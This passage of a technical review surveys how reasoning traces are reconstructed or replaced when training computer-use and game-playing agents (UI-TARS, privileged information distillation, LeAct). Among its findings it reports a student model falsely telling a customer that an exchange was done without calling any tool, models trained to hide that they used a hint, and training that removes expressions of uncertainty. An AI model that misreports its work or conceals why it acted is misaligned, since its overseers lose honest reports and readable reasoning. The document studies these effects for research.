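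A closer comparison is with a seven-billion-parameter student trained on about 27,000 recordings with the full recipe, which reached 18.5%. The comparison is still inexact because the recipe added general text and image data as well as thoughts.

Wang and colleagues also ran narrower experiments, using three formats. The shortest is a line that names the action in words, such as "Click the Insert tab", followed by the command. The middle format puts a thought before that line. The longest begins with a description of the screen.

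| What they varied | Versions | OSWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts in training | shorter, from an earlier recipe | 11.5% |
| | longer, with reflection on errors | 15.3% |
| Formats in training | thought and action only | 13.1% |
| | mixture of all three | 18.5% |
| Format at test time | action line only | 16.9% |
| | thought and action | 18.5% |
| | description, thought and action | 17.6% |

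The richer thoughts clearly made better training data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the student got better at correcting its own errors.

The results at test time matter more to anyone who reads an agent's chain of thought. When the trained student wrote the action line without a thought before it, its score fell by only 1.6 percentage points, or about six tasks out of 369. Three runs of another OpenCUA model under identical settings ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%, so the drop may be noise. The thoughts seem to have helped mostly during training. On most tasks, the student apparently didn't need to write one to find the right button, though the average could hide individual tasks on which the thought determined the click.

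OpenCUA's history format also limits how a thought can help with later steps. For earlier steps, the student sees only the action lines and a few screenshots. A plan it writes at step 3 is no longer visible at step 4 unless it writes the plan again. Wang and colleagues tried keeping the full thoughts in the history and found no benefit.

None of these experiments compares thoughts from a writer that knew the click with thoughts from one that didn't.

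### UI-TARS: an objection and a remedy

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised that issue in *UI-TARS* in January, months before the other two systems appeared. They also began with an ActRe-style prompt, and asked for particular habits of reasoning, such as breaking a task into parts, noting milestones, and trial and error. A click on "Save" that a person made without thinking may therefore be paired with a thought that carefully weighs the options.

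Qin and colleagues then object to this method. Because the writer knows the action, they argue, its thought may match the action on the surface while missing the reasoning that would lead to it. Their remedy is to hide the action. An early version of UI-TARS, written $\pi_{\text{early}}$ here, gets the task, the history and the current screen, and produces up to $k$ pairs of a thought and an action:

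$$(\hat z_i, \hat a_i) \sim \pi_{\text{early}}(z, a \mid h_t), \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

They keep a thought $\hat z_i$ only if its action $\hat a_i$ equals the recorded action $a_t$, which is rejection sampling applied to single steps. They say this ensures that the reasoning "aligns causally with the chosen action."

Part of this claim is correct. The writer has no red marker to work from and no view of later screens, so it can't leak what they show. The filter only changes how often each kind of thought appears, which is the harmless effect described in the first section. However, the early model may have already been trained on the same recordings, in which case it could reproduce the click from memory.

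The word "causally" is too strong, because the filter checks only the action. As Zelikman and colleagues warned, a model may choose an action first and then write a rationale to fit it, and the filter accepts such pairs too.

### How often luck passes the filter

Suppose a screen has four plausible buttons and the person clicked one of them. The model has no idea which is right, so it writes something reasonable and clicks each button a quarter of the time. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts matches the recording is $1 - (3/4)^k$:

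| Attempts per step | Chance that a pure guesser gets a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 16 | 99% |

With eight attempts, nine out of ten such steps enter the training data with a thought that did not contribute to choosing the right button.

Usually the model will have some idea of what to click. Suppose 20% of its thoughts contain a good reason for clicking the recorded button, and these lead to that click 95% of the time. The other 80% are guesses and lead to it 25% of the time. Good reasons then produce a match in 19% of all attempts ($0.2 \times 0.95$) and guesses in 20% ($0.8 \times 0.25$). The filter raises the share of good reasons from 20% to 49%, but about half of the thoughts it keeps are still lucky guesses.

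Drawing more attempts doesn't improve that share. Across a whole dataset, it probably worsens the share, because the extra attempts mostly add steps the model doesn't understand.

A developer could count the matches instead of stopping at the first one. In eight attempts, a model that guesses matches twice on average, while a model with a good reason should match nearly every time. Requiring, for example, six matches out of eight would filter out most lucky guesses, but also most of the difficult steps. *LeAct* (covered in a later section) scores a thought by how much it helps predict the action.

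Luck also matters more for some kinds of action than others. Typing a particular sentence by chance is very unlikely, but choosing "scroll down" by chance is easy. Clicks, which make up about 60% of the actions in OpenCUA's recordings, fall somewhere in between.

### Wrong reasons, better actions and hard steps

A thought can also lead to the right action for a bad reason. One task in OpenCUA's data is to insert a table with five rows and two columns into a slide titled "Features." Suppose the model misreads this and writes, "I need a new slide, and I can add one from the Insert menu." It then clicks "Insert," as the person did to add the table, so the pair passes. The thought may be faithful in the sense that it caused the model's click, but it gives neither a good reason for the click nor the person's reason, and a student trained on it learns to misread the task.

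The filter also treats the recorded action as the one to copy. Wang and colleagues describe the task of reopening a closed browser tab, which takes one step with Ctrl+Shift+T and many through the history menu. They also admit that their annotators didn't always know the fastest way. If the person in a recording used the menu, UI-TARS's filter would reject every attempt that used the shortcut, along with the good thought behind it. PC Agent-E's method would keep the shortcut, but it would also keep bad proposals, because it doesn't check them.

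When no attempt at a step matches the recorded action, that step gets no forward thought. These tend to be the steps where good reasoning would be most valuable. Qin and colleagues say they added thoughts to all their recordings, so the hardest steps may have kept their thoughts from the first stage, to which Qin and colleagues' own objection applies.

The UI-TARS paper doesn't report how much the second stage improved the agent. The agent did well for its time, scoring 24.6% on OSWorld against 22.0% for Anthropic's computer-use model, but many other parts of its training could explain that.

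Qin and colleagues compare the finished agent with and without thoughts. On three benchmarks that resembled its training data, the agent chose the correct action slightly less often when it wrote a thought first. They attribute this to faulty thoughts, including some about objects that weren't on the screen. A student that had learned to sound well informed might write such thoughts, but ordinary mistakes would explain them just as well.

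Thoughts gave a clear advantage when the agent could make 16 or 64 attempts at each step. But this test favors variety, because more varied attempts are more likely to include the right action. AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks that the agent had not trained on, provides better evidence for thoughts. The agent made one attempt at a time on these tasks and did significantly better with thoughts than without. So the thoughts probably do affect its actions on unfamiliar tasks, but may add little on familiar ones.

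### Working out a whole task again

Luck is much less of a problem if the filter checks a finished task instead of a single click, since a guesser would have to guess right many times in a row. In *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a later and smaller model in the same series. They had 115 successful runs from their teacher, Agent S2, a system in which several components share the planning and clicking.

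Fine-tuning the student directly on these runs, converted to its own format, lowered its success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 22.9% to 17.7%. So they turned each run into a short plan and had the student carry out the task itself using that plan. The student succeeded on 88 of the 115 tasks, and they kept the successful runs.

They then compared the two kinds of data within reinforcement learning, using a stored run whenever all the student's own attempts at a task had failed. The student reached 23.9% with the converted teacher runs and 27.3% with its own runs from the teacher's plans. This is better evidence for working a task out again than either PC Agent-E or UI-TARS provides, though it concerns entire runs and not the thoughts alone.

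However, these percentages include tasks that the student had trained on. On the tasks held back for testing, it solved 5.7% before training, 1.3% after training with the teacher's runs and 5.1% after training with its own. Having the student redo the tasks avoided most of the decline but did not improve its performance on held-out tasks. That performance improved, to 10.3%, only when the researchers also kept replacing the stored runs with the student's newer successes, which it had achieved without a plan.

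The plans may be part of the reason. The researchers removed them from the prompt before training on the stored runs, much as *STaR* deleted its hints. A thought such as "next I should open the export settings" may have come directly from the plan, and a student that can't see the plan has to work out that step on its own.

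## Teachers that hide their reasoning: learning from actions alone

The people who recorded their clicks for PC Agent-E and OpenCUA didn't record their thoughts. Commercial reasoning models do write theirs out, but the companies that sell them hide most of that text. A developer who wants to train a student on such a model can have a writer supply the missing reasoning, as in the cases so far, or train the student on the actions alone.

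### What providers return in place of the chain of thought

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the thoughts for both of those datasets, returned its full chain of thought to developers. Later Claude models return a summary instead, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic now states in its documentation that the thinking text developers see is never the raw chain of thought. The API returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, which developers send back unchanged on the next turn. Claude Mythos Preview returns no thinking text by default, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, and developers have to request the summary.

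OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini also returns summaries. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found that a typical summary had about 590 tokens, roughly a quarter as many as the reasoning it summarized.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese competitors of getting around such limits. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It says that in some prompts DeepSeek asked Claude to "imagine and articulate the internal reasoning behind a completed response" step by step, which would produce training data in bulk, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. These are one company's claims about its rivals, and only Anthropic and some partners hold the records behind them.

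If the account is right, DeepSeek collected reconstructed thoughts, even though the teacher wrote them itself. This is backward generation, because the response was already complete. Unless its original reasoning is still in the context, a model explaining a finished response can only infer the reasoning from that response, as any other writer would have to.

### How close synthetic chains come to real ones

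Nobody outside the company can compare a reconstruction of Claude's reasoning with the original. But DeepSeek-R1 publishes its chains of thought, so Zhang and colleagues could compare synthetic chains for R1's answers with the real ones. The synthetic chains averaged 4,972 tokens, about 81% of the length of R1's. Their token-overlap F1 was 52.76 out of 100. This score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

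where $P$ is the share of the synthetic chain's tokens that also occur in the real one, and $R$ is the share of the real chain's tokens that occur in the synthetic one.

An untrained baseline reached 35.36 with chains only a sixth as long as R1's, so much of the overlap comes from writing about the same problem. Overlap in pairs of neighboring words was much lower, at 29.72.

A perfect F1 would not show that two thoughts give the same reasons, because the score ignores word order. The cook might think "There's soy sauce, so I don't need salt" or "There's salt, so I don't need soy sauce." These thoughts contain the same words and score 100, but they give opposite reasons for opposite actions. Two thoughts can also give the same reason with hardly a word in common. The measurements establish only that the synthetic chains resemble R1's in length and vocabulary.

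Zhang and colleagues care more about how well models learn from the chains. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model and a small Llama model, and tested both on competition mathematics (MATH500) and on science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam (JEEBench).

| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers only | 61.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
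| Synthetic chains | 71.8% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| R1's real chains | 72.2% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Training on synthetic chains worked better than training on answers alone on both exams. Llama did as well with synthetic chains as with real ones on JEEBench, but on MATH500 it scored 50.2% with synthetic chains and 59.6% with real ones. In a more favorable setup, synthetic chains sometimes did better than real ones. Qwen scored 74.4% on MATH500 with synthetic chains, answering about eleven more questions correctly than with R1's real chains. On a programming test, Llama did worse after training on either kind of chain than it had before training.

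Zhang and colleagues attribute the cases where synthetic chains won to their tidiness. The synthetic chains run straight to an answer that was already known, whereas R1's real chains contain backtracking and dead ends. Peng and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, consider this tidiness a fault. Exam scores can't show which view is right for an agent on a long, unfamiliar task. They also can't show that the synthetic reasoning matches R1's, because students sometimes improve even when they train on wrong reasoning, as a later section describes.

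Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the synthetic chains for GPT-5.4 mini match the hidden ones, and that this doesn't matter for teaching a student. The match is important, though, for anyone who wants to read the student's thoughts as an account of why it acts.

### Practicing with the teacher's actions as hints

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) train a student without trying to recover the teacher's thoughts. The student attempts each task itself, writing its own thoughts and taking its own actions, and earns a reward if it succeeds. During training, its prompt can contain a hint drawn from the teacher's actions. This hint is "privileged information", an older term for information that a learner has in training but not afterward.

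The difficulty is getting from the first situation to the second. Penaloza and colleagues use the same model for both and change only its prompt. They call it "the teacher" when it has the hint and "the student" when it doesn't. The actual teacher is the stronger agent that supplied the actions, so "hinted mode" and "unhinted mode" are clearer names.

Let $x$ be the task, $I$ the hint, $\tau$ everything the model writes during one attempt, and $R(\tau)$ the reward. The hinted mode produces attempts with probability $p_\theta(\tau \mid x, I)$ and the unhinted mode with probability $p_\theta(\tau \mid x)$. The parameters $\theta$ are the same in both. Training pursues two objectives, and the one for the hinted mode is

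$$J_{\text{hinted}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, I)}\big[R(\tau)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, I)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward when the model acts with the hint. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from what it would write without the hint, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. This part of the training treats the unhinted mode as fixed, so it trains only the hinted mode.

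The objective for the unhinted mode uses the same attempts:

$$J_{\text{unhinted}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, I)}\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid x)}{p_\theta(\tau \mid x, I)}\,R(\tau)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, I)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here the hinted mode stays fixed and the unhinted mode moves. The fraction is needed because the hinted mode wrote the attempts: it weights each one by how likely the unhinted mode would have been to write it. The full objective mixes the two:

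$$J = \alpha J_{\text{hinted}} + (1 - \alpha) J_{\text{unhinted}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the model trains only to reproduce good hinted attempts without the hint. This is close to *STaR*, which kept only the successes. Penaloza and colleagues instead compare several attempts at a task, then make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. In an early two-stage version of their method, imitating only successful hinted attempts did worse than fine-tuning on the teacher's original thoughts, while learning from failures as well did better.

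At $\alpha = 1$, the model trains only with the hint in its prompt. Its performance without the hint still improves, because both modes share parameters.

### What the KL penalty does

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{\tau} q(\tau) \log \frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}$$

It gets large when $q$ often produces something that $p$ hardly ever does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hinted mode opens with a certain thought in 40% of attempts and the unhinted mode in 20%. This adds $0.4 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.28$. If the hinted mode instead opens by quoting an item number in 50% of attempts and the unhinted mode in 0.1%, this adds $0.5 \times \ln 500 \approx 3.1$.

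One of the paper's sample tasks shows where such a number might come from. A customer wants to return a dumbbell set and a yoga mat. The teacher identified the customer, opened the order, read two ten-digit item numbers, and used them to file the return. A hint that contains the complete calls reveals those item numbers at the start, so the hinted mode could file the return without opening the order. The unhinted mode could not guess them. The penalty therefore pushes the hinted mode to look the item numbers up, which the unhinted mode can learn to do.

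This makes the penalty a defense against hindsight leaks, and none of the pipelines in the previous two sections had a similar defense. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so it isn't a strict filter.

It also doesn't test what caused an action. Suppose the hinted mode picks its next tool straight from the hint and then writes, "I should check the order before doing anything else." The unhinted mode might well have written the same sentence, so the penalty is small.

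### Three kinds of hint, and a version in which the student acts alone

Penaloza and colleagues tried three kinds of hint:

- *Tool calls with arguments.* The model sees every action in full, such as a request for the details of a particular order.
- *Tool names only.* The model sees which tools the teacher used and in what order, and has to work out the arguments.
- *Self-written summaries.* The model that is being trained reads a successful trajectory and sums it up in two or three sentences.

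The summaries can contain more than actions. In the paper's example, the model also reads the customer's messages and the tools' replies, and its summary mentions that the cancellation succeeded. The hint therefore reveals the result of an action in advance.

The same paper tests a second method, on-policy self-distillation, which several groups proposed at about the same time. ("On-policy" means that a model learns from its own attempts.) Here the unhinted mode makes the attempts:

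$$J_{\text{self}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(\tau)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, I)\big)$$

The hinted mode only assigns a probability to each token the unhinted mode has generated. The penalty grows when the unhinted mode generates tokens that the same model would be unlikely to generate with the hint. The student is therefore never trained on reasoning generated with the hint, though the hint still influences it through the penalty.

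### Results with and without the original thoughts

The teacher was DeepSeek V3.1, an open model, so Penaloza and colleagues could record its thoughts. They left these thoughts out of the hints but used them to train other students for comparison. The two main tests were TravelPlanner and τ-Bench. In TravelPlanner, an agent plans a trip within a budget and other constraints, with 45 training tasks and 180 test tasks. In τ-Bench, it serves simulated customers of an online shop, with 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks. The researchers based each hint on DeepSeek's shortest successful run at the task. DeepSeek had solved only 300 of the 500 shop training tasks, so the student practiced the other 200 without a hint.

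The table gives success rates for two Qwen3 students, with 8 and 4 billion parameters. "RL" means reinforcement learning without hints.

| Training | TravelPlanner, 8B | τ-Bench shop, 8B | TravelPlanner, 4B | τ-Bench shop, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning on actions | 29.8% | 12.8% | 20.8% | 15.2% |
| Fine-tuning on actions and original thoughts | 26.0% | 16.5% | 21.1% | 12.4% |
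| RL alone | 27.5% | 23.9% | 25.1% | 15.2% |
| Fine-tuning on actions, then RL | 31.3% | 23.5% | 23.3% | 17.6% |
| Fine-tuning on actions and original thoughts, then RL | 32.3% | 29.1% | 26.4% | 23.3% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5% | 27.3% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Privileged information distillation, best variant | 44.1% | 31.1% | 33.8% | 25.3% |

On TravelPlanner, the larger student scored 44.1% without seeing any of DeepSeek's thoughts, compared with 32.3% for the student that trained on those thoughts and then did reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, which is more than eighty times the student's size, scored 45.0%. The two other variants of the method scored 40.7% and 41.1%, so the lead doesn't depend on picking the best $\alpha$. In the shopping environment, the lead was only two percentage points, or about two tasks, and DeepSeek was far ahead with 51.3%.

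These figures are somewhat inflated because Penaloza and colleagues scored each run at its best three consecutive checkpoints and reported the best configurations they found. This raises every method's scores, but probably most where there are three kinds of hint and three values of $\alpha$ to choose from.

The fine-tuning results are mixed. Adding the original thoughts made the larger student worse at travel planning but better in the shop. It made no difference to the smaller student's travel planning, but made that student worse in the shop. After reinforcement learning, however, the students that had trained on thoughts were ahead in all four comparisons, by 1.0 to 5.7 percentage points. Training on the thoughts seems to have been more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning than on its own.

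A third student, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, needed the original thoughts. It failed every task on both tests, even with hints in its prompt, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's actions alone raised its scores to only 2.4% on TravelPlanner and 0.7% in the shop, while including the thoughts raised them to 6.4% and 15.2%. Penaloza and colleagues therefore fine-tuned this student with the thoughts before adding the hints in reinforcement learning. It reached 14.1% and 18.6%, compared with 12.4% and 16.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning from the same start.

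The pattern was similar on search tasks outside the training domains. The smaller Qwen student did best when it had trained on original thoughts, and the larger one did best when it had practiced with hints. An action list seems to be enough for a student that can already work out how to get from one action to the next, but other students need to see some reasoning.

### Which hints help

A hint that changes the model's behavior a lot is hard to learn from. In privileged information distillation, students generally ended up weaker when the hinted and unhinted modes behaved very differently at the start. On τ-Bench, training only the unhinted mode worked best with bare tool names, the hint that changed behavior the least. But a hint can also change behavior too little. When the model trained only in the hinted mode with tool names, the two modes soon became almost identical. The model had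 learned to ignore the hint, and it did worse than with no hints.

On-policy self-distillation mostly did better with richer hints. A follow-up paper, *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026), examined what the hints should contain by giving the hinted mode different parts of successful trajectories by the open model GLM-5.2. The students got no task reward and learned only from the hinted mode's grading. The table covers two students with 4 billion parameters each, one that writes a long chain of thought before it answers (the "reasoning" student) and one that doesn't. The household tasks come from AlfWorld, and the shop tasks from a successor to τ-Bench.

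| Contents of the hint | Household, ordinary student | Shop, ordinary student | Shop, reasoning student |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 10.4% | 36.7% | 62.6% |
| Actions | 71.7% | 44.2% | 61.9% |
| Actions and thoughts | 84.0% | 51.6% | 59.0% |
| Actions and observations | 86.9% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| All three | 87.9% | 49.1% | 51.5% |

On the household tasks, the teacher's thoughts added 12 points when the hint otherwise contained only actions, but only one point when it also contained the observations. The thoughts may have helped there mainly by repeating what the teacher had seen. On the shopping tasks, the thoughts helped the ordinary student, but the observations hardly did. None of these hints helped the reasoning student, and the longer ones made it much worse.

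Hiding a teacher's thoughts therefore weakens the student in some settings, but a developer who logs the agent's tool calls usually has the observations too, and these can make up for much of the loss.

Such gains may not show that the student learned from the hint. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested self-distillation in mathematics, where the hint is a worked solution. The largest lasting gains came when the grading copy had its thinking mode switched on and the student had it switched off. In that setup, the student did as well or better when the grader saw no solution, scoring 15 points higher at 4 billion parameters. The student's gains came from the grader's thinking mode, not from the solution.

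For agents, by contrast, the evidence suggests that the content of the hint matters. Zou and colleagues repeated the household experiment with hints from the wrong task. The student reached 87.9% with the right trajectory, 34.8% with a trajectory from a different household task, and 5.4% with one from another domain, which is worse than before training. Penaloza and colleagues' comparison with hint-free reinforcement learning also suggests this.

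### Copying from the hint

A model can exploit a hint without doing the work the hint describes. When Zou and colleagues used a trajectory with the teacher's thoughts as the reasoning student's hint, the student took no action in 33% of the shop conversations, compared with 0.7% when the hint left out the thoughts. In one conversation where it took no action, a customer asked to exchange some earbuds. The student replied that the exchange had gone through and quoted the order number and refund from the hint, without having called a single tool. The teacher's thoughts described what it had looked up and done, and the student presented that account as its own.

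A milder version of this occurs in mathematics. Qiu and Agarwal gave models the solutions to problems the models had never solved, and the models began to solve many of them. But a third of these improved answers closely followed the supplied solution, and fewer than half worked as self-contained derivations.

Information that a model can only copy may neither help nor harm the student much. Zou and colleagues changed the household game so that finishing a task revealed a passcode, and only the passcode counted for the score. With the passcode in its prompt, the model succeeded 98.1% of the time. Training on that hint left the student's success rate unchanged, because the student had no way to learn an arbitrary code for a task it hadn't seen. The success rate doesn't show whether the student's failed runs changed, for instance by ending more often in invented codes.

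Manner is easier to pick up than facts. In on-policy self-distillation, the signal for a token $y$ after the text $h$ is roughly

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid h, I)}{p_\theta(y \mid h)}$$

The signal is positive for tokens that the hint makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. Suppose that at some point the unhinted mode has a 10% chance of writing "maybe", and the hinted mode, which knows how the task turns out, has a 1% chance. The signal is then $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and training makes "maybe" rarer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the mathematical work on self-distillation, concludes that an informed grader rewards what the solution already implies and discourages words of deliberation such as "wait" and "maybe."

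The student still needs that deliberation, because it doesn't know the solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that suppressing expressions of uncertainty too strongly can make a model reason substantially worse, even if it trains only on correct solutions. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, report that such grading can damage how reasoning models search for a solution. According to Robert and Qader's summary, the drop was as much as 17% of the original score.

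Action lists may be safer in this respect. Robert and Qader rank them among the hints that reveal the least of the solution, though they warn that this ranking has only partial support. But a list that includes every action's arguments, down to the item numbers, reveals quite a lot.

Phrases like "maybe" and "I'm not sure" are among the most useful parts of a chain of thought for someone monitoring an agent. A student that stops using them because of this kind of training sounds more certain, although its knowledge hasn't improved.

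### Removing the word "hint"

Penaloza and colleagues wrapped each hint in tags that marked it as secret and told the model never to mention it. The prompt for tool-call hints also said that the model's reasoning would train future agents that had no access to the secret. The models mentioned the hints anyway, and words such as "hint" had a very high KL divergence because the unhinted mode was unlikely to produce them.

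They then subtracted 0.1 from the model's reward for each occurrence of "hint," "secret," "privileged" or a similar phrase. Mentions still became more frequent during training, though somewhat more slowly, and the penalty had no noticeable effect on success rates. When the trained models worked without hints, mentions did not increase.

It is right to remove these words for the unhinted mode, where a student that writes "according to the hint" is citing a hint that doesn't exist.

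In the hinted mode, the same words may be the most faithful part of the thought. Take two constructed thoughts from the return of the dumbbell set:

> The hint lists the return tool next, so I'll file the return.

> The order has arrived and the customer has confirmed, so I'll file the return.

If the model took its action from the hint, the second thought hides the cause that the first one states. The penalty favors the second thought, which supports the action better and is better for a student to learn, since the student can check both facts itself. But the penalty doesn't make the hinted model rely on those facts. The model can satisfy it by changing its wording while still taking its actions from the hint. It could even write "following the correct sequence" and avoid the banned words.

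In a sample trace from an early TravelPlanner run, the model's thought ends with "Avoid mentioning hints, just present the plan logically." The model had picked up the instruction to hide its source and repeated it in its chain of thought, where a reader would look for that source.

Researchers can test whether a model still relies on a hint by changing the hint, but not by counting words. In one version of the passcode game, Zou and colleagues kept the trajectory in the hint but replaced the correct passcode with a wrong one. The hinted model's success rate changed by 25 points, so in many runs it must have been taking the code from the hint. Penaloza and colleagues report no such test for the thoughts their models wrote under the penalty.

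## LeAct: keeping only explanations that help predict the action

Cheng and colleagues measured how well a model could predict an action without the accompanying thought, and deleted thoughts that were unnecessary for the prediction. LeAct, which a Princeton group published in July 2026, uses a similar measurement to choose which reconstructed thoughts a student trains on. Most of its teachers are game solvers, which produce no thoughts. It also uses successful runs by frontier language models on a robotics benchmark.

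### What a poker solver works out

Yang and colleagues use solvers based on counterfactual regret minimization. Such a solver repeatedly plays the game against itself. At each decision, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it followed, and shifts probability toward the actions with the largest totals. The average of its strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

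The main test game is Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker. Each player holds one private card, and one public card lies on the table. A player whose card pairs the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. In one example, the player holds a seven, the public card is a three, and the opponent has just bet. The solver's strategy is to fold 62% of the time, call 38% and never raise.

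The 62 to 38 split is hard to explain. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that when an equilibrium strategy mixes two actions, both have the same expected value. So nothing about the seven makes folding better than calling. The frequencies matter because an opponent could bluff freely against a player who always folded such hands, and could bet only good cards against one who always called. The reason for the split therefore concerns all the hands the player might hold. Wang and colleagues warn that a language model can write a plausible rationale for one hand and still get the frequencies wrong.

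### The loop

The student, the open model Qwen3-8B, writes its own explanations and then grades them. Each round has four steps:

1. The student reads the state of the game and a vague description of the solver's strategy, such as "Fold: often; call: sometimes; raise: never." It writes eight explanations of why this strategy makes sense.
2. The student reads the state again with one of the explanations but without the description, and states how often it would take each action.
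3. The two explanations that bring it closest to the solver's strategy go into the training data, provided they beat the student's own reasoning.
4. The student trains to write the explanation from the state alone, followed by the solver's exact frequencies. It also trains on the same explanations in its role as the writer in step 1.

Write $x$ for the state, $y$ for the expert's action and $z$ for the thought. The score is

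$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the student's probability. The second term is the student's average performance with thoughts it writes forward, estimated from four of them. A candidate with a positive $\Delta$ is therefore more useful than the student's usual thoughts.

In an example from an earlier draft of the paper, the player has a pair of kings, and the solver raises 70% of the time and calls 30%. An explanation in favor of folding because the board is scary scores −0.05, one for calling to keep the pot small scores +0.04, and one for raising to win more scores +0.18.

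When the solver mixes actions, Yang and colleagues average $\Delta$ over its frequencies. This is the same as measuring how far the explanation reduces the KL divergence from the solver's strategy to the student's. For the seven, the draft has the student splitting its choice almost evenly between the three actions at first, then folding 58%, calling 40% and raising 2% with the explanation in view. The divergence falls from 0.44 to 0.02, a gain of 0.42. (The draft prints 0.84, which doesn't follow from those frequencies.)

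These frequencies come from the student's written output and may differ from the probabilities it assigns internally. A check on a larger Leduc game compared the two. When at least one candidate explanation had a positive score based on the written frequencies, the explanation ranked first by the internal probabilities also had a positive score 89% to 98% of the time. Across all candidates, the two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.65.

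### Why the exact weight has a second factor

The derivation of $\Delta$ treats the thought as a hidden variable, an unobserved link between the state and the action. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) applied this view to questions and answers, and *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) applied it to ordinary text. LeAct adapts the second paper's method to actions.

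The student can reach action $y$ by way of many thoughts, so its total probability of choosing $y$ is a sum over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Training should raise this total, but nobody can add up every possible thought. Sampling forward thoughts gives an estimate, though on hard problems few of them lead to the right answer, as *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out. It is more efficient to sample from a writer $q(z \mid x, y)$ that knows the action. To keep the total correct, multiply and divide by $q$:

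$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z q(z \mid x, y)\, \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{q(z \mid x, y)}$$

The fraction is the weight each sampled thought should have in training. It corrects for the writer producing some thoughts more or less often than the student would. If the writer produces a thought ten times as often, each copy counts a tenth as much.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so we can divide them all by $p(y \mid x)$:

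$$w(z) = \underbrace{\frac{p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}}_{e^{\Delta}} \times \underbrace{\frac{p(z \mid x)}{q(z \mid x, y)}}_{\rho}$$

The first factor measures how much the thought helps the student choose the expert's action. The second, $\rho$, is the probability that the student would write the thought without knowing the action, divided by the probability that the writer would write it. It is tiny for a thought that only someone who had seen the action would write. The KL penalty in privileged information distillation, from the previous section, is the average of $-\log \rho$ over text generated in the hinted mode.

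LeAct leaves $\rho$ out, and an example with invented numbers shows what that can do. The expert raises, and the student would raise with probability 0.2. Thought A is an argument from the cards that weaker hands will still call. Thought B is an observation that it is the player's turn. Thought C is an assertion that raising is the best strategy here.

| Thought | $p(y \mid x, z)$ | $e^{\Delta}$ | $\Delta$ | $\rho$ | Exact weight |
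|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues from the cards | 0.6 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B: adds nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: states the answer | 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.50 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Thought C scores highest on $\Delta$ alone, but with the second factor included, A scores far higher and C's score is close to zero. The student can learn to write A because it can see the cards. It can learn to write C only by choosing the action before giving any reason.

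### Whether dropping the factor is safe

Yang and colleagues leave $\rho$ out because it is difficult to compute in practice and because it measures whether the writer exploited the action rather than whether the thought is useful. They argue that this doesn't change the ranking of the candidates as long as $\rho$ is about the same for all of them.

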